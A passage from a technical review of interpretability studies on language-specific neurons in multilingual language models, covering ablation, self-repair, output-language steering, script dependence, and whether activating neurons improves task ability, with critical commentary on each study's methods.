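Each group may partly compensate for the loss of the other, but NLL can produce the same pattern without any compensation. Suppose the correct token competes with one other token and leads it by 4 in the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Its NLL is then 0.018. If removing either group alone reduces the lead by 2, the NLL rises by 0.11. If neither group compensates for the other, removing both reduces the lead by 4, to 0, and the NLL rises by 0.67, about three times the sum of the separate rises.

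Compensation does occur in other parts of language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, in several models. It described this compensation as imperfect and noisy.

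In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing the three main heads for this task reduced the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

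Their method finds backups by measuring how much a head's importance grows after the main heads are removed. They used a stricter control than a random set of equal size. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage, size of the change in output, and depth. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups. Recovery was 0.40, compared with 0.94 after removing the main heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar search could look for neurons that become important for French only after the known French neurons are removed.

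Ahmad and colleagues suggest that apparent compensation doesn't require anything to switch on. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons in each of four models carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They changed these core neurons gradually and measured how the contribution of later components changed:

contribution = own + γ · dose

The number γ is fixed for each component. If γ is negative, the component counteracts the core neurons' signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of these, including feed-forward neurons. On this account, removing a core neuron also removes the counteracting response to its signal, so the measured damage is smaller than the neuron's own contribution.

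These experiments covered a single answer token in one task, and the researchers chose the later components for their links to words about truth and falsity. It is not known whether later components similarly offset the contributions of language neurons. If they do, a small rise in NLL after zeroing the English neurons could mean either that these neurons contribute little or that later components offset much of their contribution. Measuring the later components before and after the ablation could help distinguish these cases.

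## Can setting these neurons change the language of the output?

In a steering experiment, the model writes its own text, and the researcher checks which language it uses. To make a model answer a French question in German, for example, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Take the neurons that a selection method has assigned to French (the source language) and to German (the target language).
2. Suppress the French neurons by setting them to zero or to their average over other languages.
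3. Set the German neurons to their usual values on German text, either the mean or the median.
4. Hold both sets at these values while the model generates its answer.
5. Run the answers through a language classifier, usually one called fastText, and count the share that it labels as German.

Some researchers leave out step 2. Others add the German average to each neuron's current value in step 3 instead of replacing that value.

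A high share of German answers shows that the altered neurons can control the output language, but not that they hold the model's knowledge of German. The German words and grammar the model needs could come from any of the weights that the intervention left unchanged. Similarly, adding "Answer in German" to the prompt changes the output language without supplying German grammar.

The classifier also doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense. When Kojima and colleagues set the Spanish neurons of a small XGLM model, one of the texts it produced was a repetitive list of South American countries. Steering experiments therefore need a separate measure of quality.

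### The first experiments, in 2024

Tang and colleagues wanted to stop LLaMA-2 70B from answering questions in the wrong language. They raised the LAPE neurons for the question's language to their average values in that language. GPT-4 again graded the answers.

| Language | Right language, normal | Right language, steered | Grade, normal | Grade, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 99% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
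| French | 73% | 90% | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% | 93% | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% | 97% | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% | 99% | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The average grade rose by only 0.16, though Tang and colleagues describe the improvement in quality as remarkable. Switching off random neurons had changed grades by up to 0.26, and only the Spanish gain is clearly larger than that.

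The Indonesian result is still impressive because steering moved nearly all the answers into Indonesian without a visible loss of content. Before steering, most of the answers were in the wrong language, yet their average grade was among the highest, so the language of an answer seems to have had little effect on GPT-4's grades.

These questions were already in the language the model was supposed to answer in, so steering only had to strengthen an existing cue. Tang and colleagues give only one example of the harder task, answering in a different language from the question. With the Spanish neurons turned off and the Chinese neurons' activations raised, the model answered a Spanish question about time management with sensible advice in Chinese, although its first word was the English "Time".

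Kojima and colleagues tested steering both with and without a prompt. To steer toward a language, they fixed 2,000 neurons (the top and bottom 1,000 in their ranking for that language) at their median values for that language, without suppressing any other language's neurons. Without a prompt, the average share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in the smallest XGLM model and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 15% to 36%.

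BLOOM wrote Japanese in 97% of cases after the intervention and never before it, although its training data did not officially include Japanese. Kojima and colleagues suggest that some Japanese text got into the data unintentionally. If so, setting the neurons could bring out an ability that the model already had but normally didn't use.

In the test with a prompt, the models had to translate English sentences "into a target language" that the prompt didn't name. Translation quality was measured by BLEU, which compares the wording with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On FLORES sentences, Llama-2-7B almost never translated into the intended language without intervention. With the neurons set to fixed values, it did so in 58% to 77% of cases, depending on the language, and the German BLEU score rose from 2.6 to 17.7.

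In BLOOM and XGLM, the intervention changed the output language without producing a translation. BLOOM's output was German in 56% of cases, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3. It often wrote something unrelated to the source sentence or repeated the English. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch".

The neurons had little influence on the output language when the prompt named one. When the prompt asked Llama-2-7B for German, holding the Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese neurons at constant values produced those languages in at most 3% of cases. Doing the same with the German neurons raised the share of German output from 96% to 99% but lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Setting neurons this way can therefore make a translation worse when the model would have produced the right language anyway.

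The one exception was when the prompt asked for Japanese, where fixing the Chinese neurons switched the output to Chinese in 96% of cases. Kojima and colleagues link this to the overlap between the two languages' neurons in this model. They suggest that naming a language activates its neurons, which then counteract those of other languages. Suppressing the named language's neurons as well would have tested this explanation.

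The number of altered neurons also matters. In the smallest XGLM model, the share of Spanish text generally rose as Kojima and colleagues altered more neurons, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 from each end of the ranking. Beyond that, the text deteriorated until the classifier no longer labeled it as Spanish.

### Adding, replacing and suppressing in newer models

Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested steering between 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, using neurons selected by LAPE. They asked six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language and tried to make the model answer in another. They compared three ways of activating the target neurons:

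- **Replacement** sets each neuron to its average in the target language.
- **Addition** adds this average to the neuron's current value.
- **DiffMean** adds the difference between the neuron's average in the target language and its average in the other 20.

The table shows the share of answers in the target language at the 5% setting, their largest selection of neurons.

| Method | Activating the target only | Also suppressing the source |
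|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Addition | 43.3% | 55.4% |

Suppressing the source language's neurons raised the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points with every method. Using more neurons also helped. The best method's success rate rose from 42.3% at the 1% setting to 55.4% at the 5% setting, although the number of German neurons, for example, grew almost sevenfold.

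Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works best because it disturbs the model less. It preserves the differences between a neuron's values on different tokens, whereas replacement removes them. But addition can also produce larger activations. Suppose a German neuron averages 0.6 on German text and is close to zero on French text. At the start of a French prompt, both methods bring it to about 0.6. Once the model is writing German, the neuron would already be at about 0.6, and addition raises it to about 1.2. A fair comparison would also include replacement with larger values.

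Steering worked best for languages that are well represented in the training data, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German. One would expect this if the neurons control which language the model writes in, while its ability to write that language depends on the rest of the model. The rates for individual pairs are rough because each pair was tested on only six questions, so a single answer changes a rate by 17 percentage points.

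Gurgurov and colleagues also asked 70 questions in English while switching off the neurons for one major language after another, without activating any. With only the English neurons off, the model answered in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. With the French neurons off as well, the answers shifted mainly to Russian. The model still gave some answers in English, French and Spanish after the neurons for those languages were off, so the selected sets don't fully control whether the model uses a language.

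### What a 90% success rate can mean

Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) report an average success rate of over 90% for amplifying LAPE neurons in 15 languages, but their measure is much easier to satisfy than a change in the output language. They gave small Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs models incomplete factual sentences, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compared the probabilities of the answer in two languages:

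δ = log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the source language)

An intervention counts as successful if it raises δ by any amount. For example, raising δ from −12 to −11 is a success, although the source-language answer is still about 60,000 times as likely as the other one.

Even switching neurons off can score well on this measure. For Indonesian sentences, setting the English neurons to zero shifted the probabilities towards English in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 and 100% in Gemma 2. This may be because these neurons have slightly negative activations on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them a little. The measure counts even a very small shift as a success.

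The translation tests by Rahmanisa and colleagues give better evidence of steering because the models had to write text. The researchers set each of the target language's neurons to the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in that language. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English with the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

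| Model and target language | Language not named, normal | Language not named, amplified | Language named, normal | Language named, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| SeaLLMs, Indonesian | 0.5 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2, French | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 2, Indonesian | 0.3 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 16.3 |

Amplification recovered most of the quality that naming the language would have given in SeaLLMs, but little of it in Gemma 2. When the prompt already named the language, amplification usually changed the score only slightly, and the largest loss was 6 points, for Turkish in Gemma 2. This agrees with Kojima and colleagues' finding that the neurons have the most influence when the prompt doesn't name the language.

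Amplification did little to improve other abilities. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested six models on one set of knowledge questions and two sets of common-sense reasoning problems. Amplifying the neurons for the question's own language raised accuracy by an average of only 0.2 percentage points across the three tests. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by an average of 3.0 points, and by 7.2 points in the worst combination of model and test. For most languages, perplexity improved modestly when their own neurons were amplified, but it worsened by a larger amount when another language's neurons were amplified.

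Gurgurov and colleagues report a more favourable result for Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, where adding another language's average values usually improved task performance modestly or left it unchanged. The gains were most consistent between related languages, but some scores fell in reading comprehension and logical inference. Rahmanisa and colleagues used different models and tasks, but the strength of their intervention may also matter, because they replaced each neuron's value with an unusually high one.

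### Why English is hard to leave

In September 2026, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reported that steering results depend on whether the English neurons have a positive or negative mean activation on English text. The table shows the share of outputs in the intended language, averaged over six other languages. The paper used 400 text samples per language.

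| English neurons altered | From English into another language | From another language into English |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by LAPE (61) | 1% | 97% |
| Positive mean (68) | 15% | 96% |
| Negative mean (all) | 75% | 71% |
| Negative mean (68 highest-ranked) | 76% | 43% |

The paper concludes that the positive neurons produce English output, while the negative ones form a "functionally distinct circuit" that switches the model away from English. The last row shows that the larger number of negative neurons doesn't explain why they can switch the model away from English.

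According to the appendix, the intervention steers from English into French by setting the English neurons to their average over the other languages and the French neurons to their French average. To steer from French into English, it does the same with the languages swapped. For LAPE, it sets the source-language neurons to zero instead of the average. This probably matters little, since LAPE's neurons are mostly inactive outside their own languages.

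The paper calls the change to the source neurons suppression, but this is misleading for English, because the English neurons its method selected are on average less active on English text than on other text. To steer the model away from English, the intervention moves the negative ones to their average over the other languages, which therefore raises the activations of most of them.

Raising the 68 positive neurons switched the output to English 96% of the time, and raising the 68 negative ones switched it away from English 76% of the time. Lowering them worked less often, 15% of the time for the positive neurons and 43% for the negative ones. These results suggest a simpler explanation than two circuits. Lowering a set removes one signal about the language, but other neurons may still supply the same information, while raising a set adds a signal that the rest of the network has to counteract.

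On this reading, both groups could belong to a single mechanism that distinguishes English from other languages. The full negative set also worked about equally well in both directions, which doesn't fit the description of a circuit for switching away from English. To show that the groups form separate circuits, the paper would have to trace which components feed into each group and which later components respond to it, but it doesn't.

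### The other language's neurons matter too

Whether steering succeeds depends on the target language as well as the sign of the English neurons. The 15% average for the positive neurons comes entirely from Chinese (39%) and Japanese (49%), since the rate was zero for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The difference may come from the neurons whose activations the intervention raised for Chinese and Japanese, which the paper doesn't list for this test.

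The main test probably used neurons that several languages share. In the appendix, steering Llama-3.1-8B from English into Chinese never worked with single-language neurons alone, but adding the shared ones made it work 89% of the time. With the negative English neurons, the main test reached 74% for Chinese, which would be hard to explain without shared neurons. The English set probably included shared neurons too, because it has 68 positive neurons, while only about 56 (30%) of the 188 single-language English neurons have a positive mean.

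The same problem affects steering into Chinese from the other six languages:

| Model | LAPE | Single-language neurons | With shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 51% | 20% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 14% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 73% | 99.8% |

The paper says that its method consistently does better than LAPE here, but this is true only when it includes the shared neurons.

How often LAPE steers the output away from English also depends on the model. Its success rate was zero in SmolLM3-3B and 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, but 37% in Qwen3-4B, where it nearly always succeeded for Chinese and Japanese. With shared neurons, the new method reached 60%, 87% and 95% respectively. Gurgurov and colleagues achieved 42% in Llama-3.1-8B with the same selection method as LAPE at the 1% setting. This is consistent with LAPE's failure here because their average covers questions in 21 languages,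 only one of which is English.

Steering into English is a weaker test because, according to the paper, the models often write English even after a prompt in another language. Suppressing the source language might be enough to produce English, in which case LAPE's 61 English neurons would contribute little to its 97% success rate. A default to English can't fully explain the results for the other sets, though. If each experiment altered the same source-language neurons, that default should have helped the positive and negative sets equally, yet steering with the 68 negative neurons succeeded only 43% of the time.

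An experiment that suppressed the source neurons and left the English ones alone would show how much of the switch is due to the default. The paper also reports only the output's language and the classifier's confidence in it, so its steering results don't show whether the switched text was fluent or made sense.

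## Do these neurons carry a language, its script, or ability in it?

A neuron that helps change the output language doesn't necessarily represent that language. Texts in French, Russian and Chinese differ in vocabulary, grammar, script, tokens and, unless they are translations of each other, topic. If Russian is the only language compared that uses Cyrillic, a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters counts as a Russian neuron. Neither the sign criterion nor the magnitude criterion can distinguish it from a neuron that responds to Russian in any script.

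Neurons selected on Wikipedia text also mattered for the translated sentences in FLORES, which have the same content in every language, so topic alone can't explain the results so far. Script alone can't either, because LAPE and the distribution-aware method assign hundreds of neurons each to French, Spanish and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet. To test the remaining explanations, researchers can change one property of a text, keep the others the same, and select the neurons again.

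### Changing the script and the word order

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, from April 2026, alters text in two ways. Romanization rewrites the text in Latin letters, so the Russian word for "book" becomes "kniga". This changes the script and most tokens but keeps the words and their order. Shuffling puts the words of each sentence in random order, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script and most tokens.

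The paper applied LAPE separately to the original and altered texts, then measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both selections by the number in at least one. The overlap was about 0.60 after shuffling, but after romanization it was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the two selections are the same size, about 75% of the neurons stayed the same after shuffling, compared with about 20% in Llama-3.2-1B and 40% in Llama-3-8B after romanization.

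The selected neurons therefore depend much more on the written form than on word order. But the paper's description of the native and romanized sets as nearly disjoint is too strong. LAPE selects at most 1% of a model's neurons, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The shuffling result may also be slightly inflated. Chinese, Japanese and Thai were among the most stable languages, with overlaps often above 0.7, and they don't normally put spaces between words. If the shuffling procedure split sentences at spaces, it changed these texts very little. Spacing can't fully explain the result, because Korean and Russian use spaces and were also stable.

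Romanized text did not activate the English neurons (the overlap was close to zero), so the model doesn't simply treat Hindi in Latin letters as English.

The paper also compared two romanized versions of some languages, one with accents and other marks on the letters and one without. Both use the Latin alphabet, yet LAPE again selected mostly different neurons for them, which suggests that the neurons don't respond simply to script. Removing the marks changes the spelling and the tokens, so many of the neurons may respond to particular tokens.

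### Other reasons for the low overlap

The English neurons show a weakness in the comparison. Romanization leaves English text practically unchanged, yet LAPE selected some English neurons only in the native-script run. They probably dropped out because the other languages had changed, since LAPE scores every neuron relative to all the languages in a run. Some of the turnover in Hindi or Russian neurons could have the same cause. A more direct test would keep the Hindi neurons from the native-script run fixed and measure how often they are active on romanized Hindi.

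The models may also understand romanized text less well. To check this, the paper had them translate into English and scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare each translation with a reference.

| Source language | Llama-3.2-1B, native | Llama-3.2-1B, romanized | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
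| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The paper concludes that the low overlap is a lasting property of these models and not a result of poor understanding. The Russian scores support this, since the larger model translates romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic. The Japanese scores don't support it, and Spanish can't test it because Spanish already uses Latin letters. The overlap also more than doubled from the smaller model to the larger one, which understands romanized text better. The comparison covers only two Llama models, so the overlap may keep rising as understanding improves.

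A minority of neurons are still selected when the text is romanized, and their activations carry more information about the language itself. The paper used each neuron's average activation to predict a language's family, grammar and sound system, and tested the predictions on languages left out of the fitting. Neurons selected in both scripts predicted these properties best. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the paper keeps the best result over many properties, which chance alone can raise, but the ranking was the same in the Llama and Gemma models.

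### Do the script-dependent neurons matter?

The paper then replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with their English averages while the model processed Hindi, and did the reverse for English. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its normal value. The figures in brackets are the results for the same number of random neurons.

| Text and neurons altered | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
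| Hindi, selected only in native script | 0.31 (0.97) | 7.74 (0.95) |
| Hindi, selected in both scripts | 1.05 (0.98) | 1.06 (0.99) |
| English, selected only in the native-script run | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.82 (1.00) |
| English, selected in both runs | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) |

The Hindi neurons that disappear after romanization had by far the largest effects, but in opposite directions in the two models. The paper attributes the fall to 0.31 to the smaller model switching to English, which is easier for that model to predict. This explanation works only if the perplexity was measured on text the model generated itself, because a shift towards English should make predictions worse on a fixed Hindi sentence.

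The perplexities are also suspicious. In Llama-3.2-1B, the English perplexity rose by 1,177, to 1.50 times its normal value, which implies a normal value of about 2,400. Other rows imply nearly the same figure. That is slightly higher than the perplexity Kong and colleagues got when they deliberately disrupted a model by reversing the signs of negative activations. The size of these effects is therefore unreliable, although the contrast with random neurons still suggests that the script-dependent neurons have some effect.

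The written output is more convincing. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling made the models produce words that began in Devanagari, the Hindi script, and continued in Latin letters. Random neurons did not have this effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the text mostly remained fluent, which suggests that these neurons help the model keep to one script and are less important for its grammar. (Gemma's perplexities are of little use here, because altering random neurons changed them by factors from 0.15 to 3.15.)

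According to the main text, neurons matter most if they are insensitive to changes in script or word order, but the appendix concludes that neurons tied to script matter most. The Llama results fit the appendix better, since replacing the neurons common to both scripts had little effect. The neurons that remain after word order is shuffled don't contradict this, because shuffling leaves the script unchanged.

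### Does activating the neurons improve ability?

If language neurons held a model's ability in a language, activating them more strongly might improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on English examples of two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD, and tested them in languages with lower scores. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question.

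During the test, the target language's neurons were set to fixed values computed from Wikipedia text. For neurons selected by LAPE, the table shows the percentage of correct labels on XNLI and the percentage of exactly matching answers on XQuAD.

| Model and task | Language | Unaltered | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, XNLI | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
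| Llama, XNLI | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama, XNLI | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Nemo, XNLI | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Nemo, XNLI | Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 |
| Nemo, XNLI | Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama, XQuAD | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Llama, XQuAD | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| Llama, XQuAD | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |
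| Nemo, XQuAD | Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 |
| Nemo, XQuAD | Hindi | 38 | 35 | 37 | 22 |
| Nemo, XQuAD | Chinese | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 |

No setting helped consistently. The gains on XNLI were all below one percentage point, and the few larger gains on XQuAD did not carry over to other languages or to the other model. The steep falls in Chinese are partly due to the form of the answers. When the neurons were set to their means, Nemo's exact matches fell from 47% to 24%, but its F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, fell only from 74.9 to 74.0.

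Mondal and colleagues' claim that setting the neurons to zero doesn't significantly reduce task performance is true of XNLI but not of XQuAD, where zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered exact matches by 9 to 33 points in all six cases. These neurons thus seem necessary for finding or writing the answer, even though stronger activation doesn't improve it. Ablation in other models likewise lowered performance on reading and maths questions.

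Training the neurons didn't help either. After Mondal and colleagues updated only the Vietnamese neurons within Llama's feed-forward layers, XNLI accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.1%, the same as after updating random neurons. For Hindi and Urdu, the differences were at most 0.2 points. But the training examples were in English, and LAPE's Vietnamese neurons are mostly inactive on English text, so the training probably changed them little. The experiment doesn't show what training them on Vietnamese would do. The attention layers also learned the task in every version, which left less room for the neurons to improve accuracy.

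The fixed values have another problem. Mondal and colleagues define a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function, which in these models is SiLU and can't fall below about −0.28. Yet they report an average 5th percentile of about −0.8 for Llama and −1.2 for Nemo, so they probably recorded the gate inputs, before SiLU is applied. This wouldn't affect LAPE, because SiLU preserves the sign, but it would affect the interventions. If a neuron's gate input is 2 on half of the tokens and −2 on the other half, its mean gate input is 0, while its mean activation after SiLU is 0.76. Setting the neuron to 0 would switch it off. Some of the attempts to activate language neurons may therefore have weakened them.

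### What the percentile is taken over

Mondal and colleagues also tried a selection rule of their own, because they suspected that negative activations carry information that the zero threshold misses. In their formula, a neuron's relevance to a language is

relevance = share of activations above P₉₀

where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of that neuron's activations in that language. They then select the neurons with the highest relevance.

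Taken literally, this formula can't rank neurons, because 10% of any set of values lie above its 90th percentile, apart from ties. A neuron with values near 3 in Hindi and near 0.2 in English gets a relevance of 10% in both languages, and so does a neuron whose values are similar in both.

The accompanying text mentions the "overall activation distribution", which could mean something more useful:

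- **One neuron, all languages together.** With five languages and equally many tokens from each, the five shares must average 10%. A neuron could exceed the threshold on 50% of Hindi tokens and never in the other languages. This would detect differences between languages, but the scores would depend on which languages the researcher includes, a dependence that Mondal and colleagues wanted to avoid.
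- **One language, all neurons together.** This gives a single cut-off for every neuron in that language. It avoids the dependence on other languages, but a neuron with large values everywhere would count as specific to each of them.

It is not clear which version of the calculation produced the results. Zeroing the neurons chosen by this rule had little effect in most cases, and the largest drop was 5 points in exact matches on XQuAD. Until that version is known, we can learn little from these results about whether percentiles are a better threshold than zero.

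### Can shared neurons help instead?

In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied shared neurons because language-specific ones had failed. For each language, they selected the neurons whose activations were most often above zero, then compared the selections. On their similarity scale, where 1 means identical, Arabic scored 0.47 with Hebrew, a related language, but only 0.16 with Swahili. The scores don't fully match language families, since Arabic scored slightly higher with French (0.48) than with Hebrew.

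They used the shared neurons to choose a bridge language. To translate a word from Indonesian to Hebrew, for example, they prompt the model to go through a third language, and they pick the candidate whose own neurons depend most strongly on those that Indonesian and Hebrew share. Over 15 language pairs, this raised word-translation accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points in LLaMA-3-8B and 3.5 in Mistral-7B, compared with a prompt without a bridge. On a reading test, the average gains were 6.0 and 4.5 points.

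Most of this gain comes from having a bridge language at all. For the 12 pairs that don't already include English, always using English as the bridge raised LLaMA-3's word-translation accuracy by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 9.8 for the neuron-based choice. In Mistral, English did better, with 5.0 points compared with 4.1. Choosing the closest relative in the language family tree worked worse than either.

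These results don't conflict with those of Mondal and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues did not alter any neurons to obtain the gains. They only used the neurons to help write a prompt. Their work shows that shared activity contains some information about which languages a model can usefully combine, but it doesn't show that strengthening shared neurons would improve the model's ability.

### Arithmetic with Spanish or code neurons switched off

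Another way to separate language from ability is to switch off one language's neurons and test a skill in another language. Armstrong and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of English arithmetic word problems. The table shows accuracy in percent after zeroing 2% of each model's neurons.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
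| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons left accuracy 0 to 4 points below the random baseline, while switching off the code neurons lowered it by 16 to 24 points. With 150 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so sampling noise could explain the differences for Spanish, but the drop for code is too large to explain this way.

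Using a single random set adds further noise to the baseline. In Qwen, accuracy rose with the random neurons off. Armstrong and colleagues say that subtracting this high baseline makes their estimates conservative, but it makes the estimated effect of the code neurons larger. With the code neurons off, accuracy was 17.3 points below the random baseline and 12.0 points below the unaltered model.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on the code neurons, but the confound from the beginning of this section applies here too. Programs and worked solutions to arithmetic problems both contain many digits, brackets and equals signs, so some "code" neurons may just help the model read and write these symbols. Testing the model on problems with all numbers written as words, and answers in the same form, would help separate the two explanations.

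The Spanish result shows that these models can do arithmetic in English without their Spanish neurons. It doesn't show whether they can do arithmetic in Spanish without them, and a drop in performance there could come from trouble with either the language or the reasoning. More surprisingly, switching off the English neurons in Qwen and Mistral had almost no effect beyond the random baseline, although the questions and answers were in English. So in these two models, the neurons that respond most selectively to English are not the ones that matter most for solving problems in English.

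### When one neuron has several functions

All of these experiments treat each neuron as a single unit. If a neuron responds to Hindi and also to something unrelated, such as dates, fixing its value disturbs both functions. Mondal and colleagues suggest this is probably why their interventions failed, but they didn't test it.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such functions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs a model's internal vectors as sums of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used existing dictionaries for the outputs of the feed-forward layers. The one for Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 features per layer, at most 32 of which are active on any token.

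Their method, SAE-LAPE, still counts how often an activation is above zero. A feature is specific to a language if

1. it is active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in that language, and
2. its activation probability in every other language is less than half as high.

The zero threshold makes more sense for these features than for SiLU neurons, because inactive features are exactly zero. But counting activations above zero still leaves out their size. One English feature had activations from 0.2 to 12.5, and each counted the same.

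Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 were specific to one of 15 languages. These were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues report that suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mostly in that language. They also report that counting active features identified a text's language about as well as fastText does.

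To test whether the features have a clear meaning, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The label "English" can hide other properties of a feature. One English feature was described as responding to conversational fragments with repetitions and hesitations, and another to numbers, dates and punctuation in formal writing. Neither description mentions English, so each feature may respond to a style of writing that the English texts contain.

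Sparse-autoencoder features, which are smaller units than neurons, also depended on written form. When *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* repeated its romanization test with these features, the overlap in Llama-3.2-1B was low in every layer, whereas the overlap for neurons had risen modestly to about 0.3 in the middle layers. The model may have no feature for Hindi that is independent of spelling, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn one. An autoencoder learns only features that are useful for its training text, so one trained on little romanized Hindi could lack a feature that covers both spellings even if the model represents what they have in common.
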